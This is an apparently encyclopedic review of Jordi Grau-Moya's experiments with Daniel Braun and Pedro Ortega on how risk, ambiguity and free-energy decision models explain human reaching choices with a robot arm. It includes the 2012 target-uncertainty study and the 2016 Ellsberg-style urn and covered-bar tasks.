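# Jordi Grau-Moya's experiments on risk and ambiguity in human movement decisions

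## Risk, ambiguity and the formula the experiments tested

Jordi Grau-Moya is an engineer and researcher from Terrassa, Spain, who has studied how people make decisions under uncertainty through hand movements. Between 2012 and 2016 he published three experimental studies at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, with his doctoral supervisor Daniel Braun, the theorist Pedro Ortega and others. Participants steered a cursor by moving the handle of a robot arm. The stakes were usually effort instead of money. The robot's motors could produce a viscous force, a resistance that grows with speed. The studies tested whether people choose the option with the best average outcome, or whether they shift their choices when they cannot fully trust their own estimate of the odds.

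Grau-Moya came to Tübingen in 2011 with a degree in industrial engineering. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' page *Jordi Grau Moya* lists the three series of experiments he planned. In one, people would reach for a target with more or less blurred visual feedback, and the movement would carry a cost. Another would turn Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about urns of unknown composition into a target-hitting task. The last would examine cooperation in two-player games, using computer players to vary how optimistic a partner was. All three became papers. In his thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, Grau Moya (2016) used them to examine whether people in the laboratory choose as a certain family of mathematical models predicts. He submitted the thesis in October 2016 and defended it in June 2017. He and Braun conceived all three studies, and Ortega,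 a co-author in 2012 and 2016, contributed analysis tools.

### Expected utility, risk and ambiguity

These models depart from the standard theory of choice, expected utility theory, which John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage put into its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s. In that theory, a decision-maker multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun give an example in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (2012). A basketball player can try a three-point shot that goes in half the time or a two-point shot that goes in three times out of four. Both are worth 1.5 points on average, so a player who maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer either. A risk-seeking player chooses the three-point shot, while a risk-averse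 player chooses the two-point shot.

Grau-Moya has two criticisms of the theory. First, real decision-makers lack the time and computing power to evaluate every option. Decision-making within such limits is called bounded rationality. Second, they have reason to doubt their own probabilities, which may rest on little evidence or on a mistaken understanding of the situation. This limited trust is called model uncertainty.

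The basketball player faces risk, which is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A fair coin involves only risk, but a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet also involves ambiguity. The bend is a hidden variable because it affects the payoff but cannot be observed directly. After a few hundred tosses, its effect is well known and only risk remains.

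People who reach, catch or throw are seldom told the odds in numbers. Many experiments indicate that they form estimates by Bayesian integration, which combines prior knowledge with new evidence and weights each by its reliability. Suppose a person estimates an object's position as 0 cm from experience and 2 cm from a quick glance, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The combined estimate is 1 cm. If the glance's standard deviation is 2 cm instead, its weight falls from a half to a fifth, because the weights are proportional to the inverse square of the standard deviation, and the combined estimate becomes 0.4 cm.

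A goalkeeper does something like this when he judges a ball heading for the post. He also knows that a ball just inside the post is far worse for him than one just outside. If he is a pure expected-utility maximizer, he weights those outcomes by his actual probability estimates. If he distrusts his estimates, he may give the outcome he fears extra weight, and more of it the worse his view of the ball was.

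### What movement research had found

Until about 2010, most evidence on movement favoured expected utility. People who reached for targets worth money roughly maximized their average winnings, and models that minimized average effort or error reproduced many features of ordinary movements. Exceptions included a 2009 pointing study by Wu and colleagues, and two more came from Braun's earlier work at Cambridge.

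Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had six people steer a virtual ball that drifted randomly sideways as it moved towards a target line, which it reached in one second. Participants lost points for missing the centre of the line and also for steering. In this task, a controller that minimizes the average loss makes the same correction for a given position and speed of the ball whether the random drift is weak or strong. A risk-averse controller also limits the spread of the losses, so it corrects harder when the drift is strong. Five of the six participants corrected significantly harder under strong drift when the penalty for steering was low, and four did when it was high. The experimenters also tested whether participants had not fully adjusted to the controls or preferred to hit the line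 at a right angle, and found support for neither explanation.

A year later, the same group gave participants a direct choice between a fixed effort and a gamble, reported in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011). Participants could hold the handle against a spring-like force 10 cm from the start, or they could try to hit a small target. A hit meant a shorter distance and less force, and a miss meant a longer distance and more force. For each of five levels of variance in the gamble, the experimenters looked for the average effort at which a person was indifferent between the gamble and the fixed effort. Of 14 people, nine were risk-seeking, with an indifference point above the fixed effort, three were indistinguishable from neutral, and two were risk-averse.

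So most people avoided variability in one task and sought it in the other. The samples are small, but each person made hundreds of movements, and the results are evidence against a single attitude to risk built into the motor system. Within one task, a person's attitude can be quite stable. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, a later study of 15 people, those who began by taking too much or too little risk still tended to do so on the ninth day.

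Neither Cambridge task contained a hidden variable. Participants could see the ball, and they had practised enough to know roughly how often they hit the target. Grau-Moya and colleagues gave this gap as the reason for their 2012 experiment.

### The value of an option

The models in all three Tübingen studies are based on the same formula for the value of an uncertain option. *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2016) states it most clearly.

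Start with a belief p, which assigns a probability to each way things might turn out, and a utility U for each of them. The average of U under p is the expected utility. Now let the decision-maker evaluate the option with a second belief q, bent towards the outcomes he hopes for or the ones he fears. With no limit on the bending, q would put all its weight on the best or the worst case. The formula therefore includes a charge for the departure from p, measured by relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence):

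D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

This is zero when the two beliefs agree and grows as they part. The value of the option is then the best or worst that bending can achieve once the charge is in:

V = E_q[U] − (1/β) D(q‖p)

The parameter β represents the attitude to uncertainty. The belief q maximizes V if β is positive and minimizes it if β is negative. When β is negative, the second term raises V, so it limits pessimism just as it limits optimism when β is positive. The further β is from zero, the less this term limits how far the belief is bent.

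In both cases the solution multiplies each original probability by exp(βU) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

q = p exp(βU) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(βU)]

It follows that log(q/p) equals βU − log Z, and hence that the relative entropy equals β E_q[U] − log Z. Put that into the expression for V and the two averages under q cancel. What remains is the free energy value:

V = (1/β) log E_p[exp(βU)]

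(The thesis prints a maximum where the pessimistic case needs a minimum, and an α for a β in the bent belief. The 2016 paper has the correct form.)

V approaches the worst payoff possible under p as β goes to minus infinity, the best as β goes to plus infinity, and the ordinary expected utility as β goes to zero. For small β, V is approximately the mean payoff plus β/2 times the variance of the payoff, which is essentially the trade-off that Nagengast and colleagues had measured. The full formula also depends on higher moments, such as how lopsided the distribution of payoffs is.

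For the two basketball shots it gives the following, with the hit rate under the bent belief in brackets:

| β | Three-point shot, true hit rate 50% | Two-point shot, true hit rate 75% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.98 (18%) | 1.29 (52%) |
| 0 | 1.50 (50%) | 1.50 (75%) |
| +0.5 | 2.02 (82%) | 1.66 (89%) |

For the pessimist, the bent belief cuts the three-pointer's hit rate to 18%, which alone would make the shot worth 0.547 points. The penalty for bending the belief that far adds 0.436, for a total of 0.983. The three-point shot's value moves more than the two-point shot's in both directions because its payoff varies more, with a variance of 2.25 compared with 0.75. The approximation gives the pessimist 0.94 for the three-pointer and 1.31 for the two-pointer, close to the exact values.

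### From values to choices

People do not always pick the option they value more. In the model, the probability of choosing option x is

P(x) = P₀(x) exp(αV(x)) / Σ P₀(x′) exp(αV(x′))

where the sum runs over all the options and P₀ is the habit or prior preference with which the decision-maker arrives, 50:50 in the 2016 study. The parameter α governs how reliably the better option wins. At α = 0 the player who is pessimistic at β = −0.5 shoots from either distance at random. At α = 1 he takes the two-point shot about 57% of the time, and at α = 10 about 95%.

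The rule has the same structure as the value formula. A decision-maker starts from P₀ and shifts towards options with higher value, but the rule subtracts the relative entropy of that shift, multiplied by 1/α, from the expected value. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, read α as a measure of computing resources. If someone draws options at random and keeps the best one seen so far, their choice probabilities after many draws are close to those the rule prescribes, with α corresponding to the number of draws. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a related procedure that inspects options in random order and stops at one that is good enough. In their simulation with a million options, the number inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, while the gain from each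 further increase in α shrank.

That is a reasonable argument for the interpretation, but an α fitted to someone's choices shows only how consistent those choices were. Fatigue or inattention would lower it too. Grau-Moya acknowledges that the link between information costs and the steps of an actual computation has to be worked out case by case. For the experiments, β matters more. When two options have the same expected utility, an expected-utility maximizer with any finite α and no prior preference chooses each half the time. A nonzero β can explain a consistent preference for one of them, which α cannot. The 2016 study therefore relied on probe trials, in which both options had the same expected utility.

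### Where the formula came from, and what its authors called it

Little of the mathematics was new. The control theorist Peter Whittle had used the exponential form in the 1980s to design controllers that respond to the variability of their costs as well as the average. In economics, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the pessimistic version to describe decision-makers who suspect that their model of the economy is slightly wrong and want a policy that also works well under similar models. Relative entropy measures how similar the models are, and economists call these decision-makers' preferences multiplier preferences.

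Ortega and Braun's contribution was to derive the formula and interpret it more broadly. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they had proposed that a bounded decision-maker trades the utility of an action against the cost of finding it. The thermodynamics article starts from the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to another. If this cost depends only on probabilities, is higher for less probable events and adds up over successive steps, it must be proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability, and relative entropy follows from that. The formula gets its name from physics, where the same expression is a difference in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Ortega and Braun apply it both to actions, where it describes limited resources, and to beliefs, where it describes limited trust. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the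 Bayesian Revolution* (2020) classes it as "free energy from constraints", one of two ideas called free energy in brain research.

The formula can apply to different kinds of uncertainty, and the three studies' terms changed accordingly. In the basketball table the odds are known, and β is an attitude to risk. In the 2016 paper, U is the average payoff for a given value of the hidden variable, and β distorts only the belief about that variable. A three-point shooter with a known hit rate of 50% is therefore worth exactly 1.5 points at any β. If his hit rate might equally well be 25% or 75%, the average is still 1.5, but at β = −0.5 the value drops to about 1.36. With enough observed shots, the belief narrows to a single hit rate and the discount disappears.

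In 2012 Grau-Moya and colleagues used "risk-sensitive" for a decision-maker who only partly trusted his model of an unobserved variable. Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of model uncertainty on cooperation in sensorimotor interactions*, likewise wrote of their computer player's "risk sensitivity". By 2016 Grau-Moya and colleagues treated this limited trust as an attitude to ambiguity and kept "risk" for uncertainty with known probabilities. The thesis mixes the two usages, classing the 2012 experiment under risk but renaming the computer player's setting an ambiguity parameter.

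## The 2012 experiment: reaching for a target whose position is uncertain

The hidden variable in the first Tübingen experiment was the position of a target. Grau-Moya and colleagues had six students, two women and four men, push the robot handle from a start bar to a goal bar 25 cm away and hit the 4 mm wide target halfway. The target's sideways position changed from trial to trial, following a Gaussian distribution around the middle of the workspace with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Participants had 0.6 seconds for each movement.

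On half the trials, the target stayed in view throughout. On a quarter of the trials, participants saw only five dots for 80 milliseconds, scattered around the target with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. On the remaining quarter, they saw no sign of the target. They could always see their cursor, and a high or low beep halfway signalled a hit or a miss.

Over the second half of the path, the robot could resist the hand with a viscous force, whose strength depended only on how far left or right the hand had been at the halfway point. The first block of 750 trials had no force. In the second block, the resistance rose steadily from zero at 1.5 cm left of centre to its maximum at 1.5 cm right of centre, so moving on the left took less effort. The third block reversed this. The experimenters analysed the last 500 trials of each block because some participants' movements were still unsteady early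 on. Participants were paid a flat 8 euros an hour, so hitting the target earned them no extra money and its value to them was subjective.

### How far people moved to the easy side

The first result concerns Bayesian integration, measured by the slope of the line relating the distance by which the hand missed the target to the target's position. The slope is 0 for someone who always hits the target and 1 for someone who ignores it and always goes through the centre. With the dots, the slope should lie in between, because a person should rely partly on the dots and partly on experience. The slopes rose with uncertainty (p < 0.01), as they had in Körding and Wolpert's *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004). The force had no significant effect on the slopes (p > 0.4).

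The force changed the average position of the hand. Compared with trials without force, participants who had no view of the target passed 8.1 mm further left when the left was easy and 8.0 mm further right when the right was easy. With the dots, the shifts were 2.2 mm and 3.2 mm. The standard errors were about half a millimetre. With a clear view, the hand was on average within 0.6 mm of the middle of the target, whatever the force. All participants but one showed this pattern.

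These shifts lowered the chance of a hit only slightly. With no view, a person who aims for the centre hits about 16% of the time, while one who aims 8 mm to the side hits about 12% of the time and meets about half the resistance. (This is a new calculation, not the paper's, and it leaves out the hand's variability.) With a clear view, aiming 8 mm to the side would have missed every time.

### Why an optimist should shift more when uncertain

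Let h be the target's position and a the position a person aims for, both measured in centimetres to the right of centre. The person's belief about h, after any glimpse of the dots, is Gaussian with mean m and variance s². Suppose a miss costs Q(h − a)² and, when the left is easy, effort costs ka. The average cost is then

Q(m − a)² + Qs² + ka

The uncertainty s² adds to the cost but does not depend on the aim, so it has no influence on where to go. An expected-utility maximizer should choose

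a = m − k/(2Q)

This is a constant shift to the easy side, equally large for a clear target and an invisible one.

The free energy value gives a different answer. With U as minus the total cost, and leaving out a term that does not contain a, it comes to

V = −ka − Q(m − a)² / (1 + 2βQs²)

and the best aim is

a = m − k/(2Q) − βks²

For an optimist, with β above zero, the denominator grows with uncertainty. This shrinks the penalty for missing while the penalty for effort stays the same, so the optimist gives more weight to saving effort as the target's position becomes more uncertain. Grau-Moya and colleagues paraphrase this attitude as "why not miss it in the less costly fashion". Uncertainty would push a pessimist the other way, towards the side that takes more effort. The researchers derive a rule of the same form from Whittle's control theory.

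There was almost no shift with a clear view, so k/(2Q) was very small. That leaves the last term, which should be proportional to s². With no view, s² is the variance of the target positions, 1 cm². The average of five dots has a variance of 1.5²/5 = 0.45 cm², and combining it with the prior knowledge gives an s² of 0.31 cm². The shift with dots should therefore be 0.31 times the shift with no view. The observed ratios were 0.27 for the left and 0.40 for the right, which is a good match for a model with one free number.

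### Could a risk-neutral person do the same?

Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that they could rule out a risk-neutral account, including one in which people weigh the expected loss from missing against the effort. The conclusion holds only if the loss grows with the square of the distance missed, so that missing by 20 mm is four times as bad as missing by 10 mm, but the beep was the same for both.

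Suppose instead that only hits count. The chance of hitting a narrow target with the aim shifted by δ is proportional to exp(−δ²/2s²)/s. A risk-neutral person moves aside until the next millimetre would cost as much in lost hits as it saves in effort, which happens when

δ · exp(−δ²/2s²) / s³ = constant

The constant depends on the force and on the value of a hit, and it is the same for every view. Uncertainty does matter here, because moving aside loses fewer hits when the belief about the target's position is wide than when it is narrow.

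A third possibility, between these two, is a saturating cost, which penalizes small misses almost quadratically and all large ones about equally. A common choice is an inverted Gaussian, an upside-down bell curve. If its width is w, the rule above still applies, with s² + w² in place of s².

The table compares the shifts in millimetres. The four lower rows are new calculations that assume perfect use of the dots and start from a shift of 8 mm with no view.

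| | No view | Dots | Clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, left easy | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Observed, right easy | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Optimist, quadratic miss cost | 8.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral, quadratic miss cost | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Risk-neutral, only hits count | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 to 2 |
| Risk-neutral, saturating cost, w = 5 mm | 8.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The risk-neutral account with a quadratic cost clearly fails, as the paper argues. A cost that counts only hits predicts too small a shift when the dots are shown. Its prediction is also unstable, because at that force a person with no visual information would do about equally well by moving all the way to the edge, where the resistance vanishes. The saturating cost fits the data much better, although its width was chosen to fit them.

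The comparison also depends on how much people learned from an 80-millisecond flash. If they learned less, so that s² was 0.5 instead of 0.31, the optimist should have shifted by 4 mm with the dots, which is above the observed range. The risk-neutral person who counts only hits should have shifted by 2.2 mm, and the one with the saturating cost by 3.1 mm, both within that range. Because the target positions had a variance of 1 cm², the slope with the dots should equal s² for a person who weights the dots correctly. Each participant's slope could therefore be compared with the ratio of that participant's shifts.

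For β above zero, the option with the highest free energy value is also the one with the highest average of exp(βU). With the quadratic costs above, exp(βU) is a bell-shaped reward for being close to the target, multiplied by a discount for effort. The optimist with a quadratic cost therefore makes exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is exp(βU). No data on where people aimed in this task could distinguish the two, so telling them apart would require independent evidence about how people value misses.

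### What later work found about the cost of a miss

That evidence is mixed. In another 2004 paper, *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert found that the loss from an error grew as the error raised to the power of about 1.72. A loss of this form gives the risk-neutral account little support. With the method used in the table, it gives a shift of about 7 mm with the dots and 6 mm with a clear view. Researchers have also fitted an inverted Gaussian to such data, but estimates of its width vary. One later study found a best-fitting parameter nine times as large as Körding and Wolpert's.

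Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, showed that how people weigh errors depends on the feedback they get. They secretly shifted a cursor sideways by amounts drawn from a lopsided distribution, so that getting the most hits and minimizing squared error required different hand positions. In their second experiment, 30 people who learned only whether they had hit the target aimed close to where they would get the most hits. Another 30 who saw where the cursor landed minimized something close to squared error. So did 30 who received both kinds of feedback, although aiming this way meant fewer hits and less money.

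The first experiment by Cashaback and colleagues supports the quadratic assumption made in 2012. Its participants saw their errors and received rewards on clear trials, and they still behaved as if minimizing squared error on trials with no view. Participants in the 2012 task also saw their errors on clear trials, but they got only a beep on the others, which might have led them to count hits when the target was hidden, whereas Cashaback's participants heard nothing about success on the unclear trials.

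Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017) posed the most direct challenge in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*. Sixteen people had to place a finger on the balance point of a virtual dumbbell, which was the middle of the bar when the disks were equal but was hard to judge when they were unequal. The experimenters hid the cursor during the reach and on many trials secretly displaced it by up to about 2 cm before it reappeared. In the three seconds they then had to respond, participants corrected 97% of the displacement when the balance point was easy to judge and 84% when it was hard.

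As in Tübingen, people made less effort to be accurate when they were unsure where the target was. This had no detectable effect on their scores. Acerbi and colleagues explained the reduced effort without any attitude to risk, by adding a cost of adjustment to a saturating cost of error. When they replaced the saturating cost with a quadratic one, the model no longer produced the effect of uncertainty. They also wrote that risk-sensitivity was consistent with their results, so their explanation is an alternative to the 2012 interpretation and does not refute it. Their task also involved a different kind of effort, a small correction at the end of the reach instead of a strong force that people could plan for.

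Simple assumptions about effort may also be wrong. At a 2026 conference, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf questioned the usual reliance on quadratic costs in such models (*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*). If effort does not grow in proportion to the resistance, the exact ratios in the table change for every model.

### Other explanations

Grau-Moya and colleagues considered two further explanations. The first is that people cared less about the target because they rarely hit it, whatever the reason. If so, people should also drift away from a very small target in plain sight. The researchers thought this unlikely but did not test it. Such a test would not settle the matter, because a risk-neutral person who counts only hits would also hardly move away from a small visible target. Their aim is uncertain by only a few millimetres, so moving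 aside would lose most of the hits.

The other explanation is that participants never saw how far they had missed a hidden target. The authors withheld this deliberately so that people could not learn a separate habit for those trials. They conceded that showing the miss afterwards might have reduced the shift, especially with "an eager experimenter" looking on, and added that such exposure could itself act as an extra cost. The Cashaback results suggest that seeing errors can change what people try to minimize.

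All six participants did the blocks in the same order. The shift reversed when the force did, so a steady drift to one side cannot explain the results. But the easy-right block always came last, so the larger shift with the dots on that side (3.2 mm compared with 2.2 mm) could reflect fatigue or more practice with the force, as well as a difference between left and right.

The experiment had only six participants, but each contributed 1,500 analysed trials, and a shift of 8 mm is far larger than its standard error. The effect is therefore well established for this group. It is unclear how common the effect is more widely, because finding it in five people out of six is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from roughly a third of the population to nearly everyone.

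### Biased beliefs or biased decisions?

The chapter on this experiment in Grau-Moya's thesis describes the result as a bias in participants' beliefs about the target's position, while the journal article describes it as a bias in their decisions. In the thesis, the cost depends on the target's position, whereas in the article it depends on the participant's response. The article's description matches the apparatus more closely, because the resistance depended on where the hand went, not on where the target was.

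The predictions are nevertheless the same. In the model above, the optimist's bent belief about the target has mean m − βks². Someone who sincerely believes the target is there and aims for it will move as the optimist does, apart from the small constant shift. The thesis acknowledges that belief and action are essentially the same by design in this task.

An ordinary mistake about the usual position of the targets would produce the same shifts as optimism. A person who thinks that targets are centred 8 mm towards the easy side would be off by 8 mm with no view. With the dots, he would give that mistaken expectation a weight of 0.31 and be off by 2.5 mm, and with a clear view he would not be off at all. It would be odd for him to keep making this mistake, since half the trials showed where the targets really were, but the shifts alone do not rule it out.

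Varying the uncertainty is normally a good way to distinguish the effect of a cost from that of a mistaken prior. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, showed in simulations that prior beliefs and costs can produce the same undershooting, and that trials split between two levels of visual uncertainty separate them better than the same number of trials at one level. This works because in their model a blurred view gives prior beliefs more influence without changing the cost function. In the optimistic model, however, the effect of cost grows with uncertainty in the same proportion as the effect of a mistaken prior, so the three views used in Tübingen could not separate them.

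A more promising method is to have people report their judgement in a way that takes no extra effort. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) had people move the left or right hand to report whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The researchers slowly raised the resistance on one hand to 1.8 times that on the other, and analysed only people who had not noticed. In the experiment with 14 people, the motion strength at which they gave both answers equally often shifted by 7 percentage points, showing a bias against the answer that took more effort. When the same people answered aloud, the shift was still 3 points, although speaking had become no harder.

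A bias that persists when people answer aloud cannot be only a choice of the easier movement. Hagura and colleagues traced it to the amount of evidence people required for each answer, not to a change in what they saw. It seemed to fade within seconds once people stopped making the harder movements. Such biases can occur even when people know which movement is harder. In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, a 2025 study, people who could see in advance that one button was farther away needed more evidence to choose it.

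So effort can affect judgement itself, at least for a choice between two directions. It is unknown whether it did so in the 2012 experiment, because participants reported the target's position only by moving the handle. Asking them to name the position aloud on occasional trials during a block with force would have shown whether it did.

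## The 2016 experiments: choosing between known and unknown odds

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and a second holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. Drawing a red ball wins a prize. Typically about 70% of people choose to draw from the known urn. If blue wins instead, most people still choose the known urn. This is a simple version of Ellsberg's paradox, described in Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

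Let p be the share of red balls that a person expects in the unknown urn. If they avoid this urn when red wins, p must be below a half. If they also avoid it when blue wins, 1 − p must be below a half, so p must be above a half. No single probability fits both choices. Ellsberg concluded that such choices do not reveal even approximate probabilities, although the behaviour is deliberate and a simple rule can describe it.

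The free energy value is one such rule. Its distorted belief depends on the payoffs, so a pessimist can expect too many blue balls when red wins and too many red balls when blue wins.

### Uncertainty from one's own movements

Much of the uncertainty in a throw or a reach comes from the person's own inaccuracy, whereas the uncertainty in Ellsberg's urns is external to the person choosing. In *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, Farmer, El-Deredy and colleagues (2015) contrast economic lotteries, where people are told the chance of winning, with "motor lotteries", where the chance depends on how well they can make a fast pointing movement.

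Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, gave the same people ordinary lotteries and a movement task with matching odds and prizes. People took more risks when they had to hit a target. In a second experiment, the researchers estimated how each person valued money and weighted probabilities. One pair of lotteries offered a 24% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $36, both worth $7.20 on average. Another pair had the same prizes, but with chances of 96% and 80%. People valued money similarly in both tasks. But they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little in the ordinary lotteries, and did the opposite in the movement task.

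All the targets in that study were fully visible, so it tested risk but not ambiguity. It also didn't establish why results differed between the two tasks. People might treat uncertainty about their own movements differently, or they might respond to the way each task displays the odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues investigated both issues in 2016, in experiments with 65 students.

### The urns and the covered targets

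In the urn task, two clouds of coloured dots represented samples from two urns of 100 balls each. Participants knew that one urn was half red and half blue, and they always saw 100 draws from it. They saw 0, 2, 4, 10, 50 or 100 draws from the other urn, whose mix was unknown. They had one second to choose an urn by moving the robot handle to the left or right. The computer then drew a ball from the chosen urn, and if it was blue, the robot resisted the rest of the movement. Anyone who chose the unknown urn also saw what it contained.

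Half of the 600 trials were probe trials, in which the sample from the unknown urn was either half red and half blue or empty. In the other half, the experimenters picked the urn's composition at random from eleven possibilities, ranging from no red balls to all red.

The target task replaced the urns with two bars, one fully visible and one partly or wholly hidden behind grey covers. After choosing a bar, participants saw its full width and tried to hit it, and the robot resisted them if they missed. The experimenters tripled the sideways movement of the cursor relative to the hand, which made aiming harder. They estimated each person's accuracy from 200 practice trials and kept updating the estimate, so that both bars offered an average hit rate of 50% in probe trials.

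A worked example shows what the model predicts for the urns. Count an outcome without force as 1 and one with force as 0, and suppose that a person considers every composition of an unseen urn equally likely. With β = −5, the unknown urn is worth

V = −(1/5) log ∫₀¹ exp(−5h) dh ≈ 0.32

where h is the share of red balls. The known urn is worth 0.50. At α = 10, the person therefore chooses the known urn about 85% of the time. After a sample of five red and five blue balls, the unknown urn's value rises to about 0.45 and the known urn's share of choices falls to about 62%. (These are new calculations, not the paper's.) An optimist with β = +5 shows the mirror image, choosing the known urn 15% of the time at first and 38% after the ten balls.

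### Most people reversed their preference

When they saw no balls from the unknown urn, 13 of the 16 participants chose the known urn significantly more than half the time. Two preferred the unknown urn and one was indifferent. The preference for the known urn weakened as participants saw more balls, and this trend was significant in 11 of them.

The same 16 people also did the target task, and 13 of them preferred the fully covered bar to the visible one. The preference again weakened as the experimenters revealed more, and the change was significant in 14 people. Eleven people avoided the unknown urn but preferred the covered target. Two avoided the unknown urn and were indifferent to the covered target, and the remaining three had the same attitude in both tasks.

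Carelessness cannot easily explain this, because when participants could see everything, they chose the urn with more red balls in over 93% of trials and the larger bar in over 87%.

Using force as a penalty does not seem to explain it either. Another 16 people did both tasks for points, earning one for each red ball or hit. Their choices did not differ significantly from the first group's at any level of ambiguity. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but the overall pattern was the same.

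### Bars on the screen, an urn behind them

The second experiment separated the display from the movement. Sixteen people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, chose between visible and covered bars as in the target task, but they did not have to hit anything. The width of the bar determined the share of green balls in an urn, and the computer drew a ball to determine whether they felt the force.

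Most participants still preferred the covered bar, although this preference should have disappeared if people seek ambiguity because they trust their own skill. For 14 of the 16 participants, the preference weakened as more of the bar became visible. The half of the group who had come from the target task kept the preference they had shown there, while the half who had come from the urn task changed their preferences when the display changed.

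This is good evidence that the display matters, and that people can prefer the covered bars even when their own inaccuracy plays no part. It is weaker evidence that movement has no effect. The experimenters never tested the remaining combination, in which dots would indicate the odds and the participant's own aim would decide the outcome. That task would show whether people who avoid unknown urns also avoid unknown odds shown as dots when the outcome depends on their own skill.

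The model can describe the reversal by using a negative β for a person's avoidance of unknown urns and a positive β for the same person's choice of covered bars. Grau-Moya and colleagues state that the model takes β as given and does not explain how β changes between tasks. A β fitted to the urn choices would have predicted the wrong preference for most people in the target task.

### How well the model fits, and what else does

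The model does much better within each task. Grau-Moya and colleagues rejected a simpler expected-utility model, which had α but no β, in favor of it at p < 0.01. The simpler model was easy to reject, because with accurate beliefs it predicts an even split in probe trials, and most participants plainly did not split their choices evenly.

For the urn task, the researchers also tested a model based on the work of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In that theory, a person holds several prior beliefs at once and judges each option by the worst of them. The researchers also allowed the best one, to cover people who seek ambiguity, and represented the selected belief with a single adjustable prior. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, so that lower scores are better. The free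 energy model scored 8139 and the Gilboa-Schmeidler model 8165.

The gap of 26 may reflect the penalty for extra parameters more than the fit, though a gap that large is normally strong evidence. The free energy model had two parameters per person and the rival model had three. If the researchers fitted all three separately for each of the 16 people, the extra parameters added roughly 90 points or more to the rival model's penalty. The rival model would then have matched the choices more closely and scored worse only because of that penalty.

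That possibility matters because the adapted rival model is in effect an expected-utility maximizer with a biased prior. Such a person might treat every unknown urn as if one blue ball had already been drawn from it, but otherwise update his beliefs correctly. The table compares him with the pessimist from the example, with α = 10 for both. All the figures are new calculations.

| Balls shown from the unknown urn | Pessimist (β = −5): value | Known urn chosen | One imagined blue ball: value | Known urn chosen |
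|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 85% | 0.33 | 84% |
| 1 red, 1 blue | 0.38 | 76% | 0.40 | 73% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.45 | 62% | 0.46 | 60% |
| 25 red, 25 blue | 0.49 | 53% | 0.49 | 52% |

Telling these two people apart would take a very large number of choices. Ellsberg's method is to change the winning colour. The pessimist would still avoid the unknown urn, while the person who imagines an extra blue ball would start to prefer it. In the 2016 urn task, however, blue was always the bad colour. The results therefore show that people did not act on the true odds, but a single probability might still fit their choices.

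Recent research on ambiguity has also examined people's beliefs. In one task, people could keep a sum or stake it on a lottery with up to 60% of the odds hidden. People who were bolder with known odds seemed to hold different beliefs about the hidden part than more cautious people did, and differences in their pupil responses disappeared when the researchers valued the lotteries by those beliefs. But when people can bet on only one side, a belief inferred from their bets is hard to distinguish from an attitude to ambiguity, just as the two columns above are hard to tell apart.

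### Reversing the payoffs

Grau-Moya and colleagues had twenty-five people do the second experiment's task in two versions, one with the payoffs for the bars reversed. In the normal version a blue ball brought the force, so a wide bar was good. In the reversed version a green ball brought it, so a narrow bar was good. As in Ellsberg's contradiction, someone who prefers the covered bar in both versions would have to believe that it is both wider and narrower than the visible one.

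Most people showed this contradiction when the bars were partly covered, but not when they were fully covered. In that case, people preferred the covered bar when a wide bar was good and the visible bar when a narrow bar was good, as if they believed that the covered bar was wide.

The supplement in Grau-Moya's thesis breaks the results down by participant. Eleven people preferred covered bars in the normal version, but in the reversed version they sought partial ambiguity and avoided full ambiguity. Six preferred covered bars in both versions, as expected if they had a stable liking for ambiguity. Four switched preference between versions, which a mistaken belief about size would predict. The breakdown does not describe the remaining four participants.

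The model cannot produce the mixed pattern with a single β, because a person would then either seek ambiguity at every level or avoid it at every level. Accurate expected-utility maximization cannot produce the pattern either.

The researchers suggest the cause may be the curved relationship between a bar's width and the chance of hitting it. Widening a narrow bar adds more to that chance than widening a broad one by the same amount. To give an average chance of 50%, the hidden bars must therefore be slightly wider on average than the visible one. By a new calculation, the difference is about 9% when the bar is fully covered but only 2% when the covers are half as wide. Someone who compares average widths instead of average chances will overestimate how many green balls the fully covered bar offers.

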